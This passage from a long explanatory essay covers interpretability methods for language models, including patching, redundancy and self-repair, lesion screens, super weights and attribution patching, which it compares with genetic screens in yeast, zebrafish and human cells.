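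Swapping worked less well for some kinds of content. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question, and 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Number words were the least reliable, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the chosen directions represent them badly. The resemblance to the brain is only partial, since the brain's workspace is thought to depend on recurrent loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of Gurnee's team in May and June, and the team's paper changed partly in response, so the commentary is closer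 to an open review than to an independent replication.

### Excessive doses and dormant pathways

A stronger swap is more likely to work but less like anything the model does normally. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a request for the opposite of "small" into a request for a synonym, they activated the synonym features at six times their natural level, though the change took hold at about four times. This shows that later layers can respond to those features, but it is weaker evidence that they do so at the natural level, when other signals compete. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome (1993) found that strong currents in MT made monkeys worse at judging motion, probably because the current spread to neurons with other preferences. Researchers can at least report the effect at several strengths and mark the range that occurs without intervention.

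Keeping to that range does not solve the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch of normal size can work through a pathway that is normally inactive. The problem arises when researchers patch only one direction v within a component's activation:

patched activation = corrupted activation + (p_clean − p_corrupted) × v

where p is the extent of each activation along v.

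In a hypothetical model, one component's activation consists of two numbers, a and b. Later layers do not use a, and they add b to the score for "Paris". The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The model uses other components to distinguish the prompts. In this component, a differs between them but b is always 0. The diagonal direction, v, is an equal mixture of a and b.

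| Run | a (ignored) | b (added to the score for "Paris") |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 2 | 0 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum, whole activation patched | 2 | 0 |
| Colosseum, patched along the diagonal | 1 | 1 |

The value of b is 0 for both landmarks, and the component normally contributes nothing to the choice between them. The diagonal patch still raises the score for "Paris" because the landmarks differ in a, and patching along the diagonal turns part of that difference into a change in b. This makes the direction look like where the model represents the landmark's location.

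Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. They used gradient descent to search an MLP layer for the direction that most affected the answer when patched. This direction appeared to encode the positions of the names, even though earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. A search like this selects for effect on the output, so it can select a dormant pathway as readily as a working one. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are probably common in MLP layers, because the next weight matrix cancels out many directions in these layers.

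The result may also explain some of the dispute over editing facts. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit to the weights. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

In the same task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that represented the names' positions, and they confirmed its role with further experiments on the surrounding components. They do not conclude that researchers should give up patching directions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, disputed the diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it includes some explanations that everyone would want to accept, and that the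 observed cases came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The reply gives good reason not to dismiss a direction merely because part of it has no effect on later layers, but researchers still need to check whether the remaining part varies in normal use.

Ablating the same direction would not provide that check. Removing the diagonal from the Eiffel Tower's activation changes (2, 0) to (1, −1), which lowers the score for "Paris" and makes the direction look necessary as well as sufficient. Patching a and b separately exposes the problem, because neither patch affects the answer.

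## Redundancy and interactions between parts

In the Eiffel Tower example, patching a and b separately had no effect because neither number mattered. But two parts that both matter can produce the same results. If either can do a job alone, removing one leaves the other to do it, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Geneticists often face this problem. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* reports that more than 80% of yeast genes are non-essential, meaning yeast can survive the loss of any one of them. Some of these genes matter only in conditions the laboratory doesn't reproduce. For example, yeast needs the gene for making histidine only when its food lacks histidine. In other cases, the rest of the cell makes up for the loss.

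Genes are redundant if they can do the same job. Compensation is a change in the rest of the organism that makes up for a lost gene. Redundancy can exist without compensation, as it does in zebrafish with the related muscle genes *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*. Fish without *smyd1b* have diseased muscles. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes an experiment in which extra *smyd1a* cured them, so *smyd1a* can do the job of *smyd1b*. But the mutants had not compensated by making more *smyd1a* themselves.

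In synthetic lethality, the most extreme result of redundancy, an organism survives the loss of either of two genes but dies if it loses both.

### Yeast with two altered genes

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo and colleagues (2016) looked for pairs of genes that interact across most of the yeast genome. They used automated equipment to cross strains that each had one altered gene, then measured how well the more than 23 million resulting double mutants grew. Deleting an essential gene would have killed the yeast, so they used weakened versions of those genes.

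To decide whether two genes interact, a geneticist needs to know how well the double mutant should grow if they don't. For growth, the usual assumption is that the effects multiply:

ε = growth of the double mutant − (growth of mutant A × growth of mutant B)

If one mutant grows at 0.9 of the normal rate and the other at 0.8, the double mutant should grow at 0.72. If it grows at 0.3, the interaction ε is 0.3 − 0.72 = −0.42, which is negative because the double mutant does worse than expected. The interaction is positive when the double mutant does better than expected, as can happen when both genes belong to one pathway and the first mutation has already stopped it.

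Costanzo and colleagues found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, together about 4% of the double mutants. Most are not cases of synthetic lethality. The middle of their three suggested thresholds requires ε to differ from zero by only 0.08, so a modest slowdown is enough. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as other genes. Negative interactions tended to connect genes with related functions, and the researchers could sort genes into pathways and protein complexes by comparing the genes' lists of interaction partners. Double mutants can therefore provide evidence about the function of a gene whose deletion has no visible effect on its own.

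### Calculating epistasis in a network

Epistasis is the amount by which the effect of two changes together departs from the sum of their separate effects. For two components A and B of a network, it is

epistasis = f(both removed) − f(A removed) − f(B removed) + f(intact)

where f is the readout. Suppose that f is the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento", and that the model gives these results:

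| Components removed | Readout |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| A | 3.6 |
| B | 3.7 |
| A and B | 0.5 |

Removing A alone lowers the readout from 4.0 to 3.6, and removing B alone lowers it to 3.7. If the effects added up, removing both would leave 3.3. Removing both actually leaves 0.5, so the epistasis is 0.5 − 3.6 − 3.7 + 4.0 = −2.8. A researcher who removed only one component at a time would miss most of what A and B contribute and would call both minor.

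The epistasis value depends on the scale of the readout. Suppose two components each add 2 to the difference in scores, and nothing else favours either answer. The difference is 4 in the intact model, 2 with one component removed and 0 with both removed, so the epistasis is zero. If "Austin" and "Sacramento" are the only possible answers, these differences correspond to probabilities for "Austin" of 98%, 88% and 50%. Applying the same formula to the probabilities gives about −0.28. The components appear redundant on this scale, but only because a probability near 100% cannot rise much further.

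### Dividing the credit among components

Researchers may also want a single number for how much each component contributes. One option is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. A component's Shapley value is the drop in performance when it is removed, averaged over every order in which all the components could be removed.

| Order of removal | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B |
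|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4.0 − 3.6 = 0.4 | 3.6 − 0.5 = 3.1 |
| B, then A | 3.7 − 0.5 = 3.2 | 4.0 − 3.7 = 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The Shapley values add up to 3.5, the whole loss from removing both components. A component that never makes a difference gets zero, and interchangeable components get equal values. But the average doesn't show how the components interact. Two independent components whose removal caused losses of 1.8 and 1.7 would have the same Shapley values and an epistasis of zero. An engineer could safely delete one of the redundant components but neither of the independent ones, so reporting the epistasis as well is useful.

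In 2004, Keinan and colleagues proposed using Shapley values for lesion experiments, a method called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared this method with single lesions in a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. They used simulated evolution to produce the network, changing both its wiring and its weights. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person.

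For each component they proceeded as follows:

1. Put all the components in a random order.
2. Silence those that come before the target and let the damaged network play.
3. Silence the target too, let the network play again and record the change in score.
4. Average the change over many random orders.

They used 1,000 orders, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every added component.

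When Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced neurons one at a time, a neuron that they labelled 0 appeared to contribute almost nothing, but by Shapley value it was the most important neuron in the network. Lesions of single connections had already provided some evidence of this. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, although silencing the whole neuron, with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. This is probably because a neuron without its loop keeps sending signals, but the wrong ones, while a silenced neuron sends none. That explanation fits their finding that the largest contributions came from connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

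They also found a few pairs in which a second lesion restored some of the performance that the first had destroyed. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats with damage to the visual cortex on one side stopped responding to objects on the opposite side of their view, and that damaging a midbrain structure on the other side of the brain restored some of the responses. The first lesion alone would suggest that the animal can't respond to those objects without the damaged cortex, but the second shows that it can.

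Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results, which is true if the aim is to divide credit for the score among the network's parts. But a single lesion correctly shows what happens when an engineer deletes neuron 0 and nothing else. A Shapley value is less suited to that question because it averages over many networks that have lost half their parts or more, and these are unlike the intact network.

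### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found redundancy in GPT-2 small when they tried to explain how it completes sentences about Mary and John. The model scores the right name above the other in 99.3% of cases, and they traced most of this behaviour to 26 of its 144 attention heads.

At the end of the sentence, three "name mover" heads attend mostly to the right name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked these heads out, other heads began to copy the name. These "backup name movers" hardly contribute in the intact model, so a researcher who removed heads one at a time would have had no reason to include them in the circuit. The circuit a researcher finds therefore depends on which heads they have already removed.

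In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a larger model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. First, they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, and measured how much the answer's score dropped. Second, they measured the layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the answer's score if everything else stays the same. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the score by less than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers and so should lower it by at least as much.

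Later layers partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. Some late MLP layers, which lower the score of the most likely answer in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

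Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training. McGrath and colleagues say they disproved this, because they found backups in a model trained without dropout. Their result shows that a model can develop backups without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed to those in GPT-2. The result also makes the effect more puzzling, because the model never loses a layer in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks components during training, so networks that tolerate some damage do better.

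### Several sources of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from a range of models and used ordinary text from the models' training data. They measured

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was rarely complete and varied widely from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

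Some of this repair involved no other component. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it normalises the residual stream, dividing it by a measure of the stream's size. Suppose the contributions to an answer add up to 20, one head supplies 2 of that, and the model divides by 2. The score is 10, and the head's direct effect is 1. Removing the head leaves 18 but also shrinks the stream, so the model might now divide by 1.9. The score falls only to about 9.5, so nearly half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, even though the other components' outputs did not change.

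Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The amount of compensation depends on the value that replaces the head's output. On the words where one head in the model Pythia-160M contributed most, zeroing its output shrank the normalisation divisor every time, while replacing it with a value from another text did so about 91% of the time.

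Another source of apparent repair is what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose that an early head adds x to the answer's score and that a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, but it seems to have repaired 70% of the damage. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair in a layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that responded most made up for at least a tenth of one head's effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

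*The Hydra Effect* uses two toy circuits to show why a knockout alone can't distinguish a backup from erasure. In both, part X adds an amount u to a score. With a backup, part Y adds u only if X doesn't, so the score is always u. With complete erasure, Y always subtracts whatever X adds, so the score is always 0. Removing X doesn't change the score in either circuit, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to look at what Y was doing before the removal.

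*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair can be the release of an opposition that existed before the ablation. It treats each ablation as a dose of the removed part's signal, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the reversed signal. Zeroing an activation or setting it to its mean does not reliably give a dose of 0, and the dose varies from prompt to prompt. Uneven doses could therefore explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw.

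Opposition between parts seems common in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something similar instead of merely ceasing to oppose it, particularly early in the model. However, the researchers warn that complete removal puts the model in a state it never otherwise enters. They found no such cancelling in GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup name movers.

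When a component is removed, backup components can contribute more while components that oppose the answer oppose it less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. Backup heads contributed more with each removal, while the heads that normally push against copied words did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. Reduced opposition can compensate for lost heads only until no opposition is left.

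### Spare parts or unfinished work

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which could explain backup behavior without assuming that a model keeps some heads in reserve, as the word "backup" suggests. Under this hypothesis, each layer takes the current state as a rough guess at the answer and improves it. Several heads might be able to copy a name when the residual stream signals that one is needed. The first to do so also changes the signal, so later heads no longer respond. If a researcher removes the first head, the signal remains and a later head copies the name.

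Two observations support this account. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small copy names on other kinds of text even when no head has been removed. They also start copying names when researchers feed them the residual stream that the regular name movers receive. However, Rushing and Nanda found no obvious self-repair for some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous word. They call the hypothesis speculative, and it may apply only to tasks that a single head can complete.

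### Causes that single removals miss

Philosophers of causation have a standard example of this problem, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break.

If two people throw rocks at a bottle and either throw is enough to break it, the breaking is overdetermined. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this idea to neural networks. Suppose that one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and a third predicts the names of countries. Either detector alone can raise the third neuron's activation almost to its maximum. On a text with both kinds of term, removing one detector therefore has little effect, and a search that removes one component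 at a time finds neither. This method systematically underestimates the detectors' effects in such cases, so testing more prompts of the same kind won't help.

Backup heads are closer to what philosophers call preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Mueller says that ablation would find the equivalent of Suzy's throw, but would find the equivalent of Billy's only if the researcher removed Suzy's first. If the backup compensated perfectly, ablation would miss Suzy's too, because the output would not change. However, McGrath's and Rushing's teams found that self-repair was usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a search should still find those even if self-repair hides much of their effect. Components near the search's cut-off are easier to misclassify.

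Testing every combination would solve the problem but is impossible in a large model. Mueller recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive. On a text with no geographical or political terms, activating either detector should raise the country neuron's activation, which reveals that both detectors affect it. Like any stimulation experiment, this may open a pathway the model doesn't normally use. He also recommends more varied prompts, since a text with only geographical terms would separate the two detectors without any special intervention.

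It is not clear how often the simultaneous case occurs. Mueller acknowledges that no one had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. When several components favour the same answer, their contributions usually add up, and removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

### How fish and frozen networks compensate

Organisms can compensate in a way that a trained network can't. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes a study by Rossi and colleagues (2015) of *egfl7*, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels. Zebrafish with a mutation in the gene had no obvious defects, but fish given a knockdown, which blocks the gene's messenger RNA and leaves the DNA intact, developed severe blood vessel malformations. Genes for Emilins, a related group of proteins, had become more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish.

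El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, note that such differences are also commonly explained by side effects of knockdown chemicals. But later work identified a trigger for compensation. Some mutations produce faulty messenger RNA, and when the cell destroys it, related genes become more active. In these cases the fish responds to the breakdown of the RNA, not to the missing protein, which explains why a knockdown need not set off the same response. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* adds that the response can depend on age, appearing in older fish but not in younger mutants.

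A network with frozen weights has no counterpart to this change in gene activity. After an ablation, later components receive different inputs and produce different outputs, but they follow the same rules as before. All the compensation happens within a single run of the model and does not change the weights. If a researcher removes the same head and runs the model on the same prompt a thousand times, the amount of compensation is the same every time.

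In both organisms and neural networks, how a part is removed affects how much the others compensate. A mutation and a knockdown can give different results for the same gene, and zeroing an attention head's output can change the normalisation more than replacing it with the head's output on another text.

To get something like recovery after an injury, researchers would have to resume training, so that gradient descent could adjust the surviving weights to compensate for the missing parts. Engineers already repair models after pruning them, which means deleting parts to save computation. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) adds back some of what the pruning removed. Compensating the attention layers gave a score of 58.83, compared with 57.00 for the MLP layers. These repairs persist from one run to the next, but engineers design them, whereas the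 mutant zebrafish compensate without help.

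## Screens that perturb every part in turn

In a perturbation screen, the researcher perturbs many or all components, one or a few at a time, and measures the same readout each time. A screen can be run without reason to suspect any particular component, whereas most of the experiments described so far began with one that researchers already had reason to suspect.

Geneticists connect genes with traits in two directions. In forward genetics, they mutate organisms at random, pick out those with unusual traits and then find the altered gene. They discovered *eyeless* this way, and had flies with small eyes decades before anyone located the DNA responsible. In reverse genetics, they disable a chosen gene and look for whatever changes. In a neural network, researchers running a forward screen start from a behaviour and search for the components behind it, while those running a reverse screen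 start from the components and record what each one affects. Forward screens are much easier in a network than in an organism, because the researcher always knows which component was changed.

### Thousands of knockouts in one dish

A pooled CRISPR screen disables thousands of genes in a single population of cells, ideally one gene per cell. *CRISPR knockout genome-wide screens identify the HELQ-RAD52 axis* describes one that looked for genes affecting how human cancer cells cope with cisplatin, a drug that damages DNA. Such a screen has five parts:

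1. **Library.** The researchers assemble guide RNAs for the chosen genes. The cisplatin screen used 76,411 guides for 19,114 genes, or about four per gene.
2. **Delivery.** Viruses carry the guides into the cells. *Flavivirus–Host Interaction Landscape Visualized through Genome-Wide CRISPR Screens* gives a usual limit of 0.3 viruses per cell. At that dose, chance alone would leave about 74% of cells without a guide, but about 86% of the rest would have exactly one.
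3. **Readout.** The cells grow under some pressure, in this case 14 days of cisplatin. The researchers then sequence the DNA to count the guides that remain.
4. **Controls.** Some guides target DNA that should not affect the result, and others target genes with a known effect.
5. **Analysis.** A guide that has become rarer than in a comparison population probably disabled a gene that the cells needed. Several guides for the same gene should agree.

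Counting surviving cells is a crude measure, because cells can die for many reasons. In Perturb-seq, researchers instead read each cell's guide and its messenger RNA, which shows how active thousands of genes are. An early study, described in *CRISPRing through time*, covered 24 genes that regulate other genes.

Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, extended the method to all 9,866 genes active in a line of leukaemia cells, reducing each gene's activity instead of cutting the gene. They profiled more than 2.5 million cells from two cell lines, typically over 100 per perturbation. Of the perturbations they could test in the leukaemia cells, 31.1% changed the profile detectably. 771 of these hardly affected growth, so a screen that counted survivors would have missed them.

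The profiles also helped show what genes do. Disabling genes whose proteins belong to the same complex tended to produce similar profiles, with a median correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for all pairs. Replogle and colleagues picked ten poorly understood genes whose profiles resembled those of genes involved in building ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. When they reduced the activity of each gene in a separate experiment, nine of the ten reductions caused clear defects in ribosome production.

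Each part of such a screen has a counterpart in a network.

| Part | In cells | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Several guides for each gene | A list of components, with one or more replacement values for each |
| Delivery | Viruses, at a low dose | A program that changes one component per run |
| Readout | Survival, or the activity of thousands of genes | One score, or the activations of all later components |
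| Controls | Guides with no effect, and genes with known effects | Random components or directions, and components with known roles |
| Analysis | Compare guide counts or profiles across cells | Compare scores or profiles across prompts |

A network screen resembles an arrayed screen in biology, where each perturbation has its own well, because the perturbation in every run is known. *CRISPR–Cas9 Genetic Analysis of Virus–Host Interactions* points out that in pooled knockout screens, cells without an essential gene die and disappear from the data. A network screen avoids this problem because a model that has lost an essential part still produces activations and probabilities, even if its text is useless.

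### Mutating Llama 2 and Zephyr

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*, ran such a screen on the weights of two open models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, each with about 7 billion parameters. They divided every attention and MLP matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 weights and changed one block at a time, setting all 4,096 weights to zero, to the highest value in the matrix or to the lowest. Seven billion weights make about 1.7 million blocks, so testing two values on every block takes more than three million runs for each prompt.

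The prompts asked for sorting programs, the life cycle of the fruit fly, Newton's achievements and the role of a cancer gene. Another test had 21 multiple-choice questions on international law. Hu and colleagues counted any change in the output as a phenotype. They graded its severity by the number of correct answers or, for descriptive texts, by how similar the words were to those of the normal output.

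Zeroing a block usually left the output unchanged. Setting a block to the highest or lowest value changed the output far more often, in most cases by several orders of magnitude. On the fruit-fly prompt, about 127,000 such mutations, roughly 4% of those possible, changed Llama 2's output. Harmful mutations clustered in particular rows and columns of the matrices. Some affected only one kind of task. In one of Zephyr's late MLP matrices, mutations in certain columns badly disrupted descriptive texts, but no mutation in that matrix changed an answer on international law.

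Hu and colleagues used the fruit-fly prompt to find a few mutations that made Zephyr write poems or dialogues. They then tried these "writer" mutations on 151 inputs. With one of them, 101 outputs began with the word "staring", though the model still understood most of the inputs.

Setting thousands of weights to an extreme value is a large disturbance, so a hit shows that the model is sensitive to changes there, but not what the original weights were doing. Counting every changed output also makes the screen extremely sensitive. For the descriptive and coding prompts, the program picked words partly at random, using a fixed random seed, so a tiny shift in the probabilities can change one word and, through it, every later word. The severe cases that recurred on other tasks are better evidence. In Llama 2, 421 mutations badly disrupted both the fruit-fly text and the law questions, and over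 90% of them lay in columns of at most four matrices.

### A single weight that matters

Zeroing 4,096 weights at once usually does nothing, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that some individual weights do matter. In Llama-7B, one weight in an early MLP layer matters more than thousands of other large weights combined.

| Treatment of Llama-7B | Average score on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
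|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11 | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14 | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.22 | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main activation restored | 50.09 | 720.57 |

Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

The last row of the table is a rescue experiment. The super weight produces one of the massive activations described earlier, and restoring that activation brought back part of the model's ability. The size of the recovery is uncertain because the published results may contain a copying error. Of the seven scores behind the average of 50.09, two match the intact model's to two decimal places, while a third is still 12.79, compared with the intact model's 73.51.

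Yu and colleagues found these weights without deleting billions of them one by one. They ran a single prompt and looked for an MLP matrix with an enormous value among both its inputs and its outputs. They then deleted the weight connecting those two values to test whether it was a super weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed that zeroing the published super weights ruins five models. In five others, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this test can't establish that, because a super weight need not be among the largest. The test does show that size is a poor way to choose candidates. They also found that the important weights are not useful to train. Training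 only the top-ranked weights of the small model OLMo-1B reduced its accuracy on four-choice science questions from about 61% to about 25%, which is chance, whereas training 4,096 random positions in the same kind of layer raised it to 64%.

### Removing connections until a circuit remains

A forward screen can also search for a whole circuit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote a program called ACDC for this purpose. It treats the model as a graph in which an edge is a route from one component's output to another's input. The program starts at the model's output and works backwards:

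1. Replace what one edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the intact model.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge replaced for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge.

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with numbers above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

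Because removed edges stay removed, each test depends on the earlier ones, which helps when components are redundant. In the earlier example of two components that could stand in for each other, removing A had an effect of 0.4, and then removing B had an effect of 3.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would discard A and keep B. If it started with B, it would discard B, with an effect of 0.3, and keep A. Either way it finds a circuit that works, but the order determines which component it keeps, and the circuit doesn't show that the other could have replaced it. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results.

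ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. If the readout is the right answer's lead over the wrong one, removing such a component improves the score, so the program discards it. A readout that compared all the predicted probabilities helped, but only with very low thresholds. The results were also sensitive to the choice of readout and corrupted prompts.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

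Patching each of 1,024 attention heads takes 1,024 runs for every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The researcher runs the model on the normal and the corrupted prompt, then uses the calculus from training to compute the derivative of the readout with respect to every activation. For each one,

effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × ∂(readout)/∂(activation)

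For a component with many activations, the researcher adds up the products. The derivative is the rate at which the readout changes when the activation rises very slightly, and the formula assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to the new value. Suppose instead that later layers respond to an activation a only above 3:

readout = 2 × max(0, a − 3)

| Change in a | Rate at the start | Estimated effect | True effect |
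|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| From 5 to 2 | 2 | −6 | −4 |

The estimate misses the first effect and exaggerates the second. Genes can have thresholds too. *Single-cell genomics to understand disease pathogenesis* describes an experiment in which halving the activity of either of two genes had almost the maximum effect on leukaemia cells, while other genes needed a larger reduction. A geneticist who extrapolated from the effect of a slight reduction could be badly wrong.

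*AtP* (2024) identifies two common reasons why attribution patching misses effects in language models. An attention head may already give nearly all its weight to one word, so that a slight change makes no difference although a large one would. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the method's estimates explained only about 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching, and exaggerated those effects by a factor of about two. Attribution patching still recovered known circuits better than ACDC did, probably because finding a circuit depends more on ranking the important edges near the top than on estimating their effects exactly.

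A researcher can improve the estimate by including how the rate itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second term:

correction = ½ × (new activation − old activation)² × second derivative of the readout

If the readout is a² and a rises from 1 to 3, the first formula gives 2 × 2 = 4 and the correction adds another 4, for the true effect of 8. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the later network responds, not from the component itself. They suggest quickly estimating every effect, flagging components whose correction is large compared with the first estimate, and correcting only those. When a rises from 2 to 5 in the threshold example, the correction is also zero because both derivatives are zero at the start. Splitting the change into several steps, as Zhang and Wang do for large changes, would reveal the effect.

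Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the estimates for many components err in the same direction. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error and shift all the other estimates by that amount. They use their remaining measurements to patch the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using every measurement on the largest estimates.

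### False hits and five billion pairs

If a researcher screens 1,024 heads and tests each at the usual 5% level, about 51 will pass by chance even if none of them matters (1,024 × 0.05 = 51.2). In a network screen, the random variation comes mainly from the choice of prompts.

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each head must pass at about the 0.005% level. This makes even one false hit unlikely but can hide small real effects. Another remedy limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hits among all hits. If 100 heads pass at the 5% level and about 51 would have passed by chance, roughly half of the hits may be false.

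Replogle and colleagues could use controls to estimate how many of their hits were false. Of 585 control perturbations, 11 (1.9%) counted as hits. At that rate, about 180 of the 9,608 real perturbations would have counted as hits even if none had an effect. The screen found 2,987 hits, so probably no more than about 6% of them were false hits of this kind.

With enough prompts, almost any component of a network will have a statistically significant effect, so a hit must also have a larger effect than a random control, as with single ablations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, removed an equal number of random features as its control. Researchers should then measure the top hits again on new prompts, because the largest measured effects are partly due to chance.

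Pairs are a bigger problem. To measure the epistasis between every two heads, a researcher would need

1,024 × 1,023 / 2 = 523,776

double ablations. At ten runs a second this would take about 15 hours for one prompt. A dictionary of 100,000 features has about five billion pairs, which would take almost 16 years. At the 5% level, the head pairs alone would give about 26,000 false hits. The gradient shortcut doesn't solve this, because it estimates the effect of each change separately. A researcher could test only pairs that include a strong single hit, but would then miss two spare parts that each look unimportant alone.

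### Screening features, and agents that follow up hits

Redundancy can hide effects even in screens of single features. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chatbots adopt, reports that ablating one feature rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it, partly because a dictionary can split one property across several entries. The study instead steers each feature in both directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found three features that could each be suppressed alone without harm, but suppressing all three together made a model produce placeholder text on unrelated tasks.

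A screen can also measure how specific each feature's effects are. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) ablated features in Geneformer, a network trained on the gene activity of single cells. For each feature, it compared how much the ablation disrupted predictions about the biology named in the feature's label with how much it disrupted other predictions. The median ratio was 2.36, and the ratio exceeded 10 for 12% of features. In a similar network, scGPT, none of 50 features had a ratio above 2. However, scGPT had to run with the same placeholder value for every gene's activity, so this result is weak evidence of how the network normally works.

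AI agents can now do some of the follow-up work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that receives one attention head, some initial observations and a set of tools. It is instructed to form hypotheses about the head's role and test them with patching experiments, much as a geneticist follows up a hit from a screen. The agent's conclusions are hard to check because the language model's training data may include descriptions of a well-known head, so the agent could name the head's function correctly whatever its experiments showed.

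### A Perturb-seq for networks

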